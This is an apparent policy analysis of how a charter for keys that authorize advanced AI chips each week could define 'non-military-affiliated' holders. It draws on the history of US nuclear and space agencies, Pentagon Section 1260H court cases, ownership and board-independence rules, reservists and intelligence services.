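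In both the United States and China, the military helps run export controls. An American committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. China's law divides responsibility between government departments and departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A signature scheme that adopted either country's list would therefore give that country's military a say in which bodies count as non-military.

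### How the Atomic Energy Commission became civilian

The American committee's fourth permanent member, the Department of Energy, makes nuclear warheads. A civilian department does this work as a result of a dispute in Congress in 1945 and 1946 over who should take charge of atomic energy after the war. The US Army had built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

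The War Department's lawyers wrote the first serious proposal, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill provided for nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator. An earlier draft had reserved four of the nine seats for military officers. The bill dropped the reserved seats but allowed serving officers to hold any post, including administrator.

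Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. They objected to its secrecy rules and heavy penalties, and they expected that commissioners who met only occasionally would leave the real power to the administrator, who might well be a general. Others, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill at first. Its defenders could correctly say that it would create an agency outside the War Department. Such an agency would have passed a status test even with a general in charge, which is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

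In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a commission of five full-time civilians, and President Truman backed it. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for military oversight grew. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review any commission action it thought affected the common defence. After public protests, the Senate committee narrowed the board's remit to "military applications" of atomic energy.

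This board became the Military Liaison Committee, which the War and Navy Departments appointed. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, the commission had to consult the committee on every matter that the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. The committee had no veto, but if it believed that a decision harmed the armed services, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either secretary could take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final.

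The Act also kept serving officers off the commission by forbidding its members to hold any other job. The House had voted to put the military on the commission, but its negotiators dropped that demand and won a requirement that a serving officer run the commission's Division of Military Application. The agency therefore had civilian leadership, a military officer in charge of the weapons division, and a committee of officers with a right to be consulted.

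From January 1947 this civilian agency made the country's nuclear weapons. It needed the president's express consent at least once a year to produce bombs. This requirement loosely resembles Buterin's weekly signature, although here the weapon-maker needed the permission and a politician gave it. The annual consent did little to restrain production, and by 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 warheads.

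The commission once advised the president against a major weapon. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon. Truman decided to develop it on 31 January 1950, and the commission carried out the work.

This episode is a problem for both tests. Most of the commissioners opposed the bomb even though their agency made bombs, so an agency that does military work does not always side with the military. Their civilian status may have made it easier for them to disagree with the Joint Chiefs, but the president could still overrule them. A key would have given the commission a veto that it lacked in 1950, and the president would then have had a reason to demand its signature.

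### The Department of Energy and Rosatom

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its weapons work passed to a temporary successor and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy. A semi-autonomous agency inside the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, now maintains and produces the warheads that the armed forces deploy. It has recently received about half of the department's budget. The rest pays for things like physics research, energy technology and the country's emergency oil reserve.

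National agencies are unlikely candidates for Buterin's keys, but they are useful test cases. Their history and duties are well known, and a definition that works badly for them will probably work badly for international bodies too.

The Department of Energy is civilian by the status test but plainly military by the function test. Its warheads go on missiles, and the reactors it develops with the Navy drive submarines, both of which are on the Munitions List. The US export rule does not apply to American agencies, but if it did, everyone in the department would belong to a military end user, including the staff who set efficiency standards for refrigerators. SIPRI's method would instead count only the money spent on weapons.

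The department also has a direct interest in keeping advanced chips running. El Capitan, a supercomputer at its Livermore laboratory and one of the fastest in the world, simulates nuclear warheads, now that the United States no longer tests them with explosions. Its processors belong to a family that companies also use for AI. If machines like this one needed weekly signatures, a pause would interrupt the department's weapons work. As a key holder, the department would have to weigh that loss every week, even without pressure from the military, and no status test would detect this conflict of interest.

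Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, combines the same kinds of work but is more commercial. A 2007 law made it a "state corporation", which is neither a ministry nor an ordinary company. It operates Russia's nuclear power stations, runs a fleet of icebreakers and builds reactors in countries such as Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh. It also designs and makes Russia's nuclear warheads, and its main weapons institutes are at Sarov and Snezhinsk. Rosatom is not part of the armed forces, which take charge of the finished weapons.

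Both organizations are civilian by status and military by function. Rosatom is harder to deal with in practice because outsiders cannot see its weapons budget and so cannot tell how much of the corporation is military. The result of the function test also depends on whether a drafter applies it to a subsidiary or to the whole corporation, a problem that is less apparent in the American department. Rosenergoatom, the subsidiary that runs the power stations, makes no warheads and would pass on its own, but the corporation as a whole would fail.

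It is better for a key-holding rule to assess the whole corporation, because the purpose is to find out whether a body could refuse, and a subsidiary has little freedom to refuse its parent. If the rule assessed only the subsidiary, any weapons maker could qualify by setting up a civilian company and giving it the key.

### Space agencies

NASA is a harder case than either, because it has a civilian statute and does mostly civilian work. In 1958 Congress created it as a civilian agency to run the country's space activities and required its administrator to come from civilian life. Congress made the Department of Defense responsible for any activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with the development of weapons systems", military operations or national defence, and left the president to settle doubtful cases. It also gave NASA a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, much as it had given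 the Atomic Energy Commission a committee of officers in 1946.

NASA did military work despite the division. The space shuttle flew a series of missions for the Department of Defense, beginning with a classified flight in January 1985 and continuing into the early 1990s. NASA also started the X-37 spaceplane project, which it transferred to the Pentagon's research agency in 2004. Under the wording of the US export rules, launching a military satellite supports a military end use, so NASA would have been a military end user at least in the shuttle years. It would count as civilian under a narrower function test that covered only bodies that make or use weapons.

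NASA's formal status became less clear on 28 August 2025, when President Trump added it to the agencies exempt from the federal law on collective bargaining. The law lets a president exempt an agency only if its primary functions include "intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work". Trump determined that NASA and the other agencies named in his order met that condition. He did not specify in the order which of the four kinds of work NASA does, or call the agency military.

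It is hard to read much into NASA's inclusion, because the same order also covered the National Weather Service and patent examiners. An earlier order, in March 2025, covered the Department of Energy, which is easy to understand, but also the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose benefits SIPRI does not count as military spending. The orders removed union rights and are weak evidence of what any of these agencies does.

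They do show how easily a government can change a label. NASA's engineers did the same work on 29 August as on 27 August. A president who wanted to disqualify a key holder could declare that it did national security work, and one who wanted to qualify a weapons laboratory could have Congress describe it as civilian. A rule on key holders should therefore not treat a state's own description of an agency as conclusive.

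A rival government's description of an agency is no more reliable. In February 2026, China barred 20 entities, including the Japanese space agency, JAXA, from receiving dual-use goods. Arab News' *China acts against 40 Japanese entities over military ties* (2026) reports that China accused them of helping to enhance Japan's military capabilities. The accusation has some basis. Japan's parliament removed a clause limiting JAXA to peaceful purposes in 2012, and a JAXA satellite lost in a failed launch in 2023 carried an infrared sensor for the defence ministry. But hardly any large space agency would count as civilian if carrying one such sensor were enough to make an agency military.

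### Coast guards

Coast guards in most countries rescue sailors and police coastal waters, but their legal status varies widely. The US Coast Guard is by statute a branch of the armed forces at all times. In peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and it moved to the Navy in both world wars. China's coast guard has been part of the People's Armed Police since 2018, and so comes under the Central Military Commission. The law that founded Japan's coast guard forbids organizing or training it as a military force.

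A status test therefore classifies organizations with much the same duties differently. The US export definition treats coast guards alike because it names them among the armed services. That is crude for Japan, but less so than it seems, because the prime minister could put the coast guard under the defence minister's control if the country came under armed attack. Even then, Article 43 would make the coast guard military only if Japan incorporated it into its armed forces. A key holder whose charter has a similar emergency provision might pass a status test in normal times but fail it during the crisis for which the key exists.

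### Choosing between the tests

The table applies the tests to these agencies. The third column applies the current US wording by analogy to agencies that the export rule does not regulate. The fourth uses a narrower function test, which covers only bodies that design, make, maintain or operate weapons for armed forces, or that fight alongside them.

| Agency | Status test | Function test, US export wording | Function test, weapons and fighting only |
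|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Civilian | Military | Military |
| Department of Energy | Civilian | Military | Military |
| Rosatom | Civilian | Military | Military |
| NASA | Civilian | Military, at least when it flew Pentagon missions | Civilian |
| US Coast Guard | Military | Military | Military |
| Japan Coast Guard | Civilian in peacetime | Military | Civilian in peacetime |

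If the clause is meant to secure an independent refusal, the status test is not enough on its own. It admits all three nuclear agencies, which have more reason than almost any other civilian body to keep military computing going. The function test excludes them because they do military work, and that work gives them something to lose from a pause.

Under a 3-of-3 rule with a single non-military seat, admitting one unsuitable body defeats the clause, while excluding a suitable one does little harm as long as another can take its place. This favours a function test that excludes bodies broadly, but only up to a point, because there are few major international bodies. A test that excluded any body whose work "could contribute" to military strength would rule out all of them and leave the seat empty.

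The narrow function test, with the armed forces and defence ministries excluded by name, is the best compromise considered here. It depends on what a body does, because intentions are hard to prove and potential uses are impossible to rule out. It should apply however small a share of its budget a body spends on military work, because secret budgets would make a minimum share unenforceable and even a small weapons programme can give an organization a reason to keep its computers running.

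It would still leave borderline cases open to dispute. If an international body supplied satellite images or software to armies, much as Anthropic supplies its models to US national security agencies, people could argue indefinitely over whether the body was operating a weapon.

The function test also does not measure independence directly. It would have excluded the Atomic Energy Commission, although most of its members opposed the hydrogen bomb, and it would admit a civilian agency that has never worked on weapons even if a defence minister could dismiss its director. An organization's work is evidence of what it will want in a crisis, but its ability to act on that depends on who appoints its leaders, who funds it and who can give it orders.

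## What counts as affiliation: ownership, control, contracts and people

A military can have six main kinds of tie to a civilian body. It may own part of the body, have the power to direct it, buy from it, fund it, share research with it or share staff with it. The word "affiliated" could cover any of these ties, but only some would let a military overcome the body's refusal to sign.

A body fails the control test if a military can direct its decisions, whatever the body's status or work. For a key holder, the relevant decision is whether to sign the week's authorization, so it fails if a military could obtain a signature that the holder would otherwise withhold. A military could do this if it had the legal authority to give the holder orders, or the power to appoint or dismiss enough of the people who decide.

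Looser tests count any association between the body and the military as affiliation. A university that once ran a study with an army hospital would count as affiliated, even though the army cannot make it sign anything.

The number of members a military must control depends on the body's voting rules. Suppose a board of nine controls the key. If signing requires five votes, a military needs five compliant members to force a signature. But if staff sign automatically every week unless six members vote to stop them, the military needs only four, because the other five cannot reach six. A board that must vote to approve each signature is therefore harder to capture than one that must vote to refuse.

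A military can use contracts and grants to influence a key holder, but not to command it. A defence ministry that buys software from a key holder cannot order the holder to sign, but it can threaten to buy elsewhere. That threat is serious if the ministry provides half the holder's income and trivial if it provides a thousandth. Shared research usually matters less, unless the holder depends on the military for money, data or laboratories.

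### The definition in Section 1260H

US judges have examined what affiliation means in lawsuits over the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's statutory list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The cases are only an analogy for key holders. The judges asked whether the Pentagon had reasonable evidence for its findings and did not decide for themselves whether a company was military.

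In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the current definition. A commercial company qualifies if certain Chinese bodies own or control it, if it acts as their agent, or if it is "affiliated with" them, which Congress defined as "in close formal or informal association". These bodies include the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the police, the Ministry of State Security, the industry ministry (MIIT), the commission that manages state-owned companies (SASAC), and the agency that coordinates defence science (SASTIND).

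A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor", a category named after China's policy of joining civilian and military industry. It can qualify by knowingly accepting certain kinds of state assistance, being affiliated with particular ministries, or having premises in a military-civil fusion zone.

Congress has changed the role of affiliation in its definitions more than once. A 1998 law covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled, along with others identified by US military intelligence. In 2004 Congress extended it to companies affiliated with the PLA or a Chinese ministry, because it thought the law missed firms that were helping to modernize China's forces. Section 1260H, enacted in 2021, left affiliation with the PLA out of its main definition. Congress restored it in December 2024 and added the wording about close association.

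### Xiaomi and effective control

The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021 under the older law. It relied on Xiaomi's work on 5G and artificial intelligence, and on a state award to its founder. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide whether this evidence amounted to affiliation with China's military establishment.

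The judge read "affiliated" to mean that another party effectively controlled the company, or that the company shared an owner or controller with others. Xiaomi did not meet that definition. The trade law firm Barnes Richardson quotes his finding that it was "a publicly traded company that produces commercial products for civilian use", controlled by an independent board and its controlling shareholders. The founder's award was weak evidence of affiliation, since more than 500 entrepreneurs had received it, including the makers of a chili sauce and a barley wine.

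Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing on 12 March 2021 in an opinion that Morrison Foerster's *US Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation* (2021) calls "blistering". In May the same court blocked the listing of another company, Luokung, and rejected the government's broad reading of the law, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi*. A week later the Pentagon agreed to drop Xiaomi from the list, according to Thompson Hine's *DOD Agrees to Drop Chinese Company from CCMC List* (2021).

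This standard is close to the control test. It would exclude a body that an army secretly ran through another company, but not one whose products an army merely found useful.

### Hesai and the industrial zones

Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon first listed it in January 2024 for an alleged affiliation with MIIT. While Hesai's lawsuit was pending, the Pentagon removed it from the list and immediately relisted it on four grounds.

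In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia needed only one of the four. Hesai had built or was planning development centres in two industrial zones that promote military-civil fusion, one in Chongqing and one in Shanghai. The statute covered any company "residing in" such a zone, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Hesai had dealt with the army.

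Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. Its lawyer, James Tysse, later told *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the government's reading seemed to cover almost any technology company operating in China, "even American ones". Tysse was arguing for his client, but Friedman agreed that nothing in the text protected the subsidiaries of foreign companies.

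Friedman also limited the category to companies that contribute to China's defence industry by making something with "substantial military application". The Pentagon had wanted any dual-use product to count, which he thought would cover virtually everything on sale. Hesai had wanted the law to cover only companies that supply the military, which he thought too narrow for a law about military-civil fusion. Friedman upheld Hesai's listing in July 2025, relying mainly on a news article about the military uses of laser sensors.

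Friedman applied a broad function test. It shows that Hesai's sensors could help an army, but not that an army could give Hesai orders.

### DJI and the meaning of a close association

Friedman looked more closely at affiliation two months later in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The Pentagon alleged that DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, was partly owned by the Chinese state, affiliated with MIIT, and part of a military-civil fusion zone.

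The Pentagon's claim about DJI's ownership rested on three state-owned investors. By October 2024 only one of them, Chengtong, was still recorded as a shareholder, and the Pentagon did not know the size of its stake. Friedman held that "owned" requires "some level of control" as well as possession of shares. Evidence that Chengtong took part in DJI's operational decisions might have made up for the missing figure, but he noted that the Pentagon had none.

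The alleged affiliation with MIIT had two parts. One concerned an employee, Zhang Yuxin, who was also an associate professor and had led part of a ministry research project until October 2022. The other concerned DJI's work with the ministry on a national safety standard for civilian drones.

Both sides agreed that affiliation required a close relationship. Friedman found that Zhang's former project provided little evidence about his employer, and that helping to write one standard was not enough to make DJI an affiliate. But he did not require the relationship to be military, so a close enough association with the ministry over civilian drones would have met the definition.

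The claim about the zone failed because of poor evidence. The Pentagon had confused two zones in Xi'an, and the DJI building it cited was in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. DJI had admitted in its complaint that it rented an office in one of the Xi'an zones, but the Pentagon had not used that fact in its decision.

DJI remained on the list of military companies even though the Pentagon had failed to prove ownership or affiliation. It lost the case on two other grounds. China's economic planning agency, which also helps plan for military mobilization, had recognized DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings subsidies and tax benefits. DJI's drones also had substantial military application, since forces in Russia and Ukraine had fitted them with explosives against the company's policy.

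### The appeals of August 2026

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed both of Friedman's rulings in August 2026, but it did not reconsider the meaning of "affiliated". Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, no. 25-5367, accepted that DJI probably received subsidies through its status as a technology centre, a status it shared with more than 1,600 others.

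The Pentagon had redacted its whole explanation for finding that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and Friedman had upheld the finding using evidence from elsewhere in the file. Garcia ruled that a court must judge an agency by the reasons the agency itself gave, and sent the question back so that Friedman could examine the classified version.

Four days later, Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, no. 25-5256, ruled for Hesai on procedure. The listing had damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts, so the Constitution required the Pentagon to warn the company, show it the unclassified evidence and consider its reply before making the decision final. DJI had lost on a similar complaint because it argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was implausible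 for the market leader.

The Pentagon argued that companies would use a warning to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new entities or concealing their owners. Garcia was unpersuaded in Hesai's case because the company was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The argument would be stronger against a private foundation that applied for a key and had never come under scrutiny.

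Both companies stayed on the list while the Pentagon and the lower court dealt with the rulings.

### WuXi AppTec and the wrong denominator

WuXi AppTec, which develops and tests drugs for other companies, brought the first of these cases to depend on the new wording about affiliation. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed it with a one-sentence explanation that alleged indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with SASTIND and the PLA.

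The claim about ownership came from a misread percentage. WuXi's shares made up 5.32% of an investment fund belonging to a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, but the Pentagon reported that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund held about $200,000 of its stock, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

The evidence of affiliation was a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. Five entries or groups of entries involved hospitals affiliated with universities that SASTIND supervises, and one involved the PLA General Hospital. The Pentagon concluded that WuXi had conducted the studies in partnership with these institutions. But the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". The applicants were other organizations, mostly large drug companies, including Novo Nordisk for the study at the PLA hospital.

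Boasberg blocked the listing on 7 August 2026. He pointed out that the same table named the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of these universities. If WuXi's smaller role made it an affiliate, Michigan would also count as a Chinese military company under the Pentagon's reasoning. He also doubted that "indirect affiliation" was a valid ground, because the statute seems to apply "directly or indirectly" only to ownership and control.

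The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not say how close an association must be to count. Judge Boasberg left open the possibility that laboratory work for a military hospital would be enough if the Pentagon described the work accurately and explained why it was enough. He also left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again on better evidence.

### How slight a listed tie can be

The Pentagon's June 2026 update to the 1260H list added 65 entities, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Amendments made in 2024 require the Pentagon to publish its reasons for listing entities, which appear in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Most of these reasons are a sentence or two long and cite no evidence.

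The Pentagon's only stated reason for listing Autel Robotics, a drone maker, is that it knowingly received state assistance through its designation as a "Little Giant". China gives this title to promising smaller companies in specialized fields. Hesai's lawyers told the court that thousands of companies have it, including some that sell clothing, watches and animal husbandry services. The Pentagon had a legal basis for using the title because Congress named it in the statute, but the title is almost no evidence of who controls Autel.

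Other entries give almost as little evidence. The Pentagon lists the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu for an indirect affiliation with SASAC and an affiliation with MIIT, without describing either relationship. It lists EVE Energy, a battery maker, partly because China selected it as a "Single Champion", another industrial title.

The list also includes companies whose owner is clearly identified but not military. China Three Gorges, which runs hydroelectric dams, is listed because SASAC owns and controls it. SASAC is a civilian commission that supervises state companies of every kind, so in this case the statute treats state ownership as military ownership. Anyone using this definition for key holders would first have to decide which bodies count as military, and then assess how close a holder's tie to them is.

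"Close association" is too vague for a key-holding scheme. Five years of lawsuits have established that one standards project is too little to count and that a laboratory's role might be enough, but the threshold is still unclear. With a definition based on control, investigators would at least know what to look for, such as voting rights, powers of appointment and instructions that the body obeyed.

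### Ownership thresholds

A fixed percentage is easier to apply than either standard. The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own 50% or more of it, so two owners with 25% each are enough. DJI asked Friedman to use this rule for Section 1260H, but he did not need to decide whether to do so.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports. The rule automatically extended restrictions on a foreign company to any subsidiary it owned by 50% or more. It applied to companies on the department's military end-user list and its Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to special licence requirements. The department suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, so it was due to return in November 2026 unless the department extended the suspension.

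Whether or not the rule is in force, its method of following ownership through chains of companies is useful. If an army owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, the army's economic share of B is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). But under the 50% rule, A counts as the army's company, so A's entire stake in B counts as the army's, and B is covered. This often matches actual control, because whoever directs A can cast all of A's votes in B.

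An owner can also evade a threshold by staying just below it. An army with 49% of a company would escape the rule, although it would probably win every vote if thousands of small investors held the rest. The Commerce Department partly addressed this by telling exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. For key holders, majority military ownership could lead to automatic exclusion, and a smaller stake to an investigation of who controls the votes.

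Few of the likely key holders have shareholders. In a treaty organization or a foundation, the nearest equivalent to a shareholding is the right to appoint board members or vote on the budget. The same rule could apply to those rights, adding together all the seats that military bodies fill.

### Money and independence

Stock exchanges have long had to decide whether a person with financial ties can still say no. They require most directors of a listed company to be independent of its management, and they define independence using look-back periods and financial limits.

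Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any 12-month period during that time, apart from directors' fees and some pension payments. A director who works for one of the company's customers or suppliers is also not independent if payments between the two companies in any of the past three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the customer's or supplier's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's comparable limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater.

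The 2% limit is a share of the revenue of the director's employer because the rule is about how much that employer depends on the company. A rule for key holders should likewise measure military money as a share of the key holder's income. A $5 million grant from a large defence ministry would be a negligible part of the ministry's budget but half the income of a key holder that takes in $10 million. Measuring the grant against the ministry's budget would hide that dependence.

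Numerical limits cannot capture every source of pressure, so the New York Stock Exchange also requires the board to find that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company. A Delaware judge went further in 2003, refusing to accept two Stanford professors as independent investigators of the directors of Oracle, a software company. The professors had no financial stake in the outcome, but one of the directors was a Stanford colleague and others had given or considered giving the university large sums.

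Delaware moved back towards fixed rules in 2025. Its legislature created a strong presumption that a director of a listed company is independent if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's tests. Companies had complained that they could not predict how judges would view friendships and shared institutions. Key holders would face the same uncertainty under an open-ended test, and a rival state could exploit it by challenging every holder whose refusal it disliked.

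No study shows what share of military income would make an international body give in to military pressure. A limit of 2% or 5% would be an arbitrary but workable starting point. The three-year look-back would prevent a body from qualifying by ending a large military contract the day before it applied for a key.

### Officers, reservists and veterans

Section 1260H is no guide to assessing individuals, since the version that Friedman applied expressly excluded "natural persons". His decision about Zhang also shows that one employee's outside work may be very weak evidence about an employer. For a key holder, an individual's ties matter mainly if that person has a vote on signing, has physical access to the key, or can dismiss people who have that vote or access.

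A serving officer is the clearest case of affiliation, because superiors can give the officer orders, punish disobedience and decide on promotions. Serving officers should therefore have no vote on signing, although a key-holding body could employ one as a technical adviser without giving the military control of the key.

Veterans are harder to classify because the word covers people in different legal positions. Most people who leave the US forces after a few years no longer take orders from the military. Retired career officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law, and the government can recall them to duty. Some veterans stay strongly loyal to their old service, while others become well-informed critics of it. Excluding all veterans would remove many people who understand what key holders are asked to authorize.

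A cooling-off period is a reasonable compromise. US law already uses one to protect civilian control of the Pentagon. A former career officer cannot become Secretary of Defense within seven years of leaving active duty, or ten years for a general or admiral. Congress has waived the rule three times, for George Marshall, James Mattis and Lloyd Austin, which suggests that a key-holding charter should not allow waivers if its cooling-off rule is to hold in a crisis.

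An arms manufacturer's employees are not under military command, but they may lose their jobs or security clearances if they offend the military. If one of them also sits on a key holder's board, a test like the stock exchange's would fit better than a test of military status, because the pressure comes through the employer's income.

Reservists combine a civilian career with part-time service. They take military orders only while on duty, but the government can call them up. A ban on reservists would affect some countries much more than others. In Switzerland, Finland, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, a large share of younger men are reservists because of compulsory service. A body in Geneva that excluded every reservist would lose many of its Swiss staff, most of whom never chose a military career.

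The US Army created an especially awkward case in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives directly as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising another AI company. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army on technology part-time while keeping their civilian jobs.

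All four became members of the armed forces by status, but the Army did not gain control of their employers. A commission gives the Army no votes on a company's board and no right to direct the officer's civilian work. Under the control test, Meta therefore remained as independent of the Army as it had been before the ceremony.

The commissions do show that these executives and the Army wanted to work together, and someone who has just volunteered to help an army use AI may be reluctant to switch off its computers. Unlike Swiss conscripts, the executives chose to serve, and they hold senior posts in the industry that a pause would stop. If one of them joined a key holder's board, the best course would be to treat that person, but not the whole body, as affiliated, as long as the other members could decide without that person's vote.

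A private key holder in the United States might need a change in the law before it could bar reservists from its signing committee. Federal law forbids employers to deny someone a job, a promotion or another benefit of employment because of service in the reserves, so a reservist barred from the committee could sue.

### Ties that threaten a refusal

The table applies the control test to the ties discussed above. Its limits on income and on former officers are based on the rules for directors and defence secretaries, and nobody has tested these limits on a key holder.

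| Tie to a military | Could it produce an unwilling signature? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership, or a legal power to give orders | Yes | Exclude the body |
| Power to appoint or dismiss enough members to decide a vote | Yes | Exclude the body |
| Minority shareholding | Only if other owners are too scattered to outvote it | Investigate who controls the votes |
| Contracts or grants worth more than 5% of the body's income | Possibly, through a threat to withdraw them | Exclude the body until three years after income falls below the limit |
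| Smaller contracts for non-weapons work | Unlikely | Disclose |
| Joint research, past or present | Unlikely, unless the body depends on it | Disclose |
| Industrial award, or an office in a particular zone | No | Ignore |
| Serving officer or active reservist with a vote on signing | Only if that vote could be decisive | Remove the person's vote |
| Former career officer | Unlikely, though loyalty and recall are concerns | Require seven to ten years out of service |

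The control test has to work alongside the narrow function test, because a missile manufacturer might be free of military control and still refuse to stop its own computers.

Small ties can also add up. A body that receives 4% of its income from each of three defence ministries would stay below a 5% limit on income from any one ministry, even though it receives 12% from the three combined. The limit should therefore apply to the combined total, even when the ministries belong to rival states, because militaries racing each other might still both want the chips to keep running.

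## Ties to intelligence services

A body may have close ties to an intelligence service even if no military officers sit on its board and no defence ministry funds it. Buterin's phrase "non-military-affiliated" leaves unclear whether such ties disqualify a key holder, because only some intelligence services are part of the military.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Defense Department. Its director has traditionally been a serving general or admiral who also runs the military's Cyber Command. Russia's GRU belongs to the General Staff and has its own special forces. The CIA, however, is a civilian agency outside the Defense Department, and China's Ministry of State Security is also civilian.

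These differences come more from national history than from the work the agencies do. Britain's GCHQ intercepts communications much as the NSA does, and the two share much of what they collect, but GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. France's DGSE does work similar to the CIA's but is part of the armed forces ministry. If affiliation meant control by a body with military status, the rule would exclude a key holder controlled by the NSA but not one controlled by GCHQ.

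The narrow function test, based on weapons work and fighting, does slightly better. It covers the CIA, which has flown armed drones and run paramilitary operations. GCHQ is a borderline case because it runs Britain's National Cyber Force jointly with the Ministry of Defence, and lawyers could dispute whether hacking an enemy's network counts as fighting. A service that only collected and analysed information would not be covered.

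### Two categories in US export law

US export rules divide intelligence services into two groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (section 744.22 of the regulations) applies to one group, the intelligence organizations of the armed services and the national guard. It names several, including the GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Exporters need a licence to send these organizations anything the regulations cover, even an ordinary office computer.

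Other government intelligence organizations, such as China's Ministry of State Security, are "military end users" under BIS's definition in section 744.21. For China, that section requires a licence only for goods on a particular list, so the ministry faces lighter controls than the Joint Staff's bureau.

The table applies the two definitions by analogy, since neither section restricts exports to American, British or French services.

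| Service | Belongs to | Category under the US wording |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Russia's General Staff | Military intelligence (744.22), by name |
| NSA | US Defense Department | Unclear, because it supports the armed services without being part of one |
| DGSE | French armed forces ministry | Unclear, for the same reason |
| CIA | US civilian government | Other government intelligence (744.21) |
| Ministry of State Security | China's civilian government | Other government intelligence (744.21) |
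| GCHQ | British Foreign Secretary's responsibilities | Other government intelligence (744.21) |

Until 2021, section 744.21 covered both military and military intelligence end users. Congress had ordered controls on Americans who help "foreign military intelligence services", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought these would have little effect unless it also restricted exports of all goods to the same services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) therefore created section 744.22 and removed military intelligence from the definition of a military end user, so that one shipment would not require two licences.

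That change could cause problems for anyone who copied the definition in section 744.21 into a key-holding charter. The copied text would bar the Ministry of State Security from holding keys but would expressly leave out the intelligence branches of armed forces. A lawyer would then have to argue that the words "national armed services" cover those branches.

In December 2022 Congress changed its wording to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", which made intelligence a separate category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then proposed to drop the word "military" from section 744.22. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have covered every government intelligence organization in 45 countries, along with "other entities performing functions on behalf of such entities". BIS meant this to include private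 companies that did work such as surveillance or analysis for a spy agency. The proposal, including this change, apparently never took effect.

### Whether to name intelligence services in the exclusion

Intelligence services have their own reasons to keep advanced chips running. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. By August the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A service that depends on frontier AI and expects its rivals to use it too could lose as much from a pause as an army would.

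Intelligence services are also better than armies at hiding their influence, since they employ people to set up front companies and recruit insiders. If the clause mentioned only the military, a court might conclude that its drafters had left intelligence services out on purpose, especially now that US law lists the two separately.

The first argument against naming intelligence services in the exclusion is that key holders may need their help with security. A key holder would be a prime target for foreign hackers, and some of the best defensive help comes from intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hospitals, charities and companies, is part of GCHQ. If every intelligence tie were disqualifying, a key holder in London would have to ignore the centre's warning of a break-in on the key holder's own network.

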